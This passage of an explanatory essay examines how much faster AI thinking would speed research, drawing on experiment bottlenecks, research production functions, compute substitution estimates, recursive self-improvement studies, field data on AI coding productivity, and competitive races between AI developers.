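| Run all six in sequence | 3 days | 60 days | 63 days |
| Think for the full 30 days and choose three that suffice | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Replace four with simulations | 3 days | 20 days | 23 days |
| Run all six at once | 3 days | 10 days | 13 days |

Thinking for the full 30 days amounts to 300 days of thought at the old speed. A project that does this finishes slightly sooner than one that uses faster thinking only to save time, and it needs half as many experiments. Running all six experiments at once saves the most time, but works only if no experiment depends on another's result.

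Some laboratories already run large numbers of experiments in parallel. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Smaller experiments can also be quicker. A physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping a weight from a tower.

Simulation weakens Kelly's argument most where people can use a model repeatedly. Engineers had to test the laws of mechanics against real structures, but they can now use those laws to calculate whether a new bridge will stand, without building a trial version first. Biologists can do less of this today because they understand cells much less well than engineers understand steel.

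Better ideas can shorten clinical trials too. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

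*Think Twice* also lists inventions that came long after people had the means to make them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded balloon flight was in 1783. Waiting for experiments cannot explain such a delay. Faster thinking might not have prevented it either, because a civilisation that thought ten times faster would still not have built a balloon if it never considered one.

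In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, a commenter doubts that anyone can be sure most of the limits he describes are unavoidable. That doubt is reasonable, but the possibility of an unknown shortcut is not evidence that one exists. Amodei expects the limits to slow AI heavily at first and less later, as AI helps to build better instruments and experimental methods.

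### Faster researchers and more researchers

Economists describe the output of research with a production function, a formula that relates it to the resources that go in. A common version, based on work by the economist Charles Jones, is

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} L^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the current level of technology, $\dot{A}$ is how much researchers add to it per year, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\theta$ sets the scale. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects further progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe $\lambda$ as a possible penalty for working in parallel. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

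If $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. Doubling everyone's speed doubles the rate of research if nothing else is scarce, because the same people take the same steps in the same order in half the time. To match a speed-up of $s$, a slower group would need $s^{1/\lambda}$ times as many researchers. A tenfold speed-up therefore has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in numbers if $\lambda = 0.5$, or about an eighteenfold increase if $\lambda = 0.8$.

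The condition "if nothing else is scarce" is hard to meet, because the researchers' computers, laboratories and suppliers also have to keep up. In the original example, thinking ten times faster lets a team finish only 1.43 times as many projects per year. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and no waiting, the team could get almost the same gain by doubling its staff.

The values of $\lambda$ here are only examples, and the true value can rarely be determined from data on research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the combined return to research, $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ in this formula, is about 1 for AI algorithms. That estimate is equally consistent with $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 0$ and with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.5$. In the first case, ten times as many researchers would achieve as much as researchers ten times as fast, and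 in the second, only about a third as much.

The historical evidence is also inconclusive. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation became three to four times as fast during the Second World War, when governments spent more on research and scientists worked harder, but describes the factor as subjective. *Superintelligence 6*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares public funding for renewable energy with technical progress. Funding rose steeply around 1980, but measured progress responded surprisingly little. Results may have come years later, or from private companies, so the comparison does not show that the extra effort was wasted.

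### When experiments need scarce computing power

AI research doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, but it does need experiments that use a great deal of computing power. If thinking becomes ten times faster and the supply of computers stays the same, each idea gets a tenth as much computation.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, careful thought can largely make up for missing experiments. Below 1, more thought soon becomes almost useless without them. The table shows what ten times as much thought adds to research effort if computing power stays fixed and both inputs initially carry equal weight in the formula:

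| Elasticity | Research effort with ten times the thought | With unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity $\sigma$ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. Treating raw computing power as the input gave an estimate of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so experiments close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments as the input instead, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

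The two estimates come from the same 27 observations and support opposite conclusions. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years and assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not change, but they could if it varied over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap between that ratio of nine and the assumed third shows how uncertain the figures are.

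### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Hutter quotes an argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that computing speed could grow faster and faster. If speed doubles after every two years of work, and AIs do that work on the computers they design, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed would in theory be infinite. Hutter expects physical laws to prevent speed from becoming infinite.

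A fixed wait changes the argument long before those laws matter. If each new generation of computers also takes six months to manufacture, the doublings take 30 months, then 18, 12 and 9. The time per doubling approaches six months but never reaches it. Growth is still very fast, but it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

Improving software doesn't require waiting for new chips, so recent work concentrates on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human staff or computing power. They estimate that for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

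Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain at no more than about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so 9% is probably an overestimate. They also think the gain per point is rising, and their calculation does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

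Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one by Eth and Davidson published by the research organisation Forethought, which find that past software progress alone did not make further progress easy enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. That could change if better AI also does more of the research. According to Whitfill and Wu, the two effects together could be strong enough if thought can replace computing power, but probably not if it can't.

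The loop could stall in several ways. If an AI makes one of two equally expensive parts of training almost free but can't improve the other, training costs fall by half at most. Some new algorithms may also help only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in fields where programs can check results easily, such as software and mathematics, and slower progress in messier fields. Researchers in software and mathematics also spend less time waiting for real-world processes.

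### What happened when programmers wrote code faster

The best field data so far come from software, because companies record every change to their code. These data measure the effect of AI tools rather than of faster human thought, but they show what happens when one part of a job speeds up far more than the rest.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The researchers measured output as the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that the company accepted per engineer. They compared 802 developers' output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change at the time. Output approached twice its earlier level only in April 2026, ten months after the goal was set. Individual developers'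 output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. With the strictest controls for changes over time, output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the extra pull requests were larger than before. But each reviewer had twice as many changes to handle, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review. The company did not undo changes more often than before, though some problems in code take a long time to appear.

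The study is good evidence that this measure can double under favourable conditions. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound, not an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain. The company had made pull requests a target, which gave staff a reason to produce more of them even if customers gained nothing.

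A broader study followed the work further towards the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. (LeadDev, a trade publication, gives 20% for releases.)

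Developers made 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, so they made more than twice as many commits per release as before. Some of those commits may have been smaller or less useful. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At that elasticity, with equal weights for both, 2.8 times as much AI effort would raise output by about 24%. In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

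Averages over a wider group can be much lower. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and had raised code contributions by 3.6%. The tools were older than most of those in Demirer and colleagues' study, and the estimate is not limited to committed users.

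People's own impressions of their speed are less reliable than these records. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the misjudgement is a reason to distrust the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If people overestimate by a similar factor each year, their reports can still show a trend, but not its size. People who finish their own part faster also may not notice that a colleague now has twice as much to review.

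### Deadlines and rivals

If the example project is due in 70 days, the team that needs 63 days succeeds and the team that needs 90 fails, although both would have reached the same answer.

Competition has a similar effect. Suppose two companies are developing the same drug and only the first to finish gets the patent. One needs 3 days of thought and the other 30. Each also has to wait for its own experiments, which take between 30 and 90 days, with every length equally likely. The faster thinker finishes only 30% sooner on average but wins 85% of the time. If the experiments take between 300 and 900 days instead, it wins only 54% of the time, because the difference in experiment time is usually much larger than the 27 days saved on thinking.

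When rivals respond to each other, speed also brings more turns. A company that can revise its prices daily gets about thirty turns for each one taken by a competitor that revises monthly. The extra turns help less if no new information arrives between them, since the faster company may only repeat the same decision. A rival can also cancel the advantage by speeding up equally. Patients, by contrast, benefit if every laboratory finds cures faster, even if no laboratory gains on the others.

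Cunningham and colleagues warn that during a rapid acceleration, small differences in technical skill between AI companies or countries could become large differences in power. Suppose two companies each triple the efficiency of their algorithms every year, and one is three months ahead. The leader's algorithms are about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. If both progress ten times faster and the lead stays at three months, the ratio grows to almost 16.

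Whether the lead would stay at three months depends on its cause. If the slower company is behind because it is waiting for a power station or a permit, faster thinking won't shorten the delay, and the gap will widen. If it is behind only because it has more thinking left to do, thinking ten times faster cuts the lead to about nine days, and the ratio stays at 1.3.
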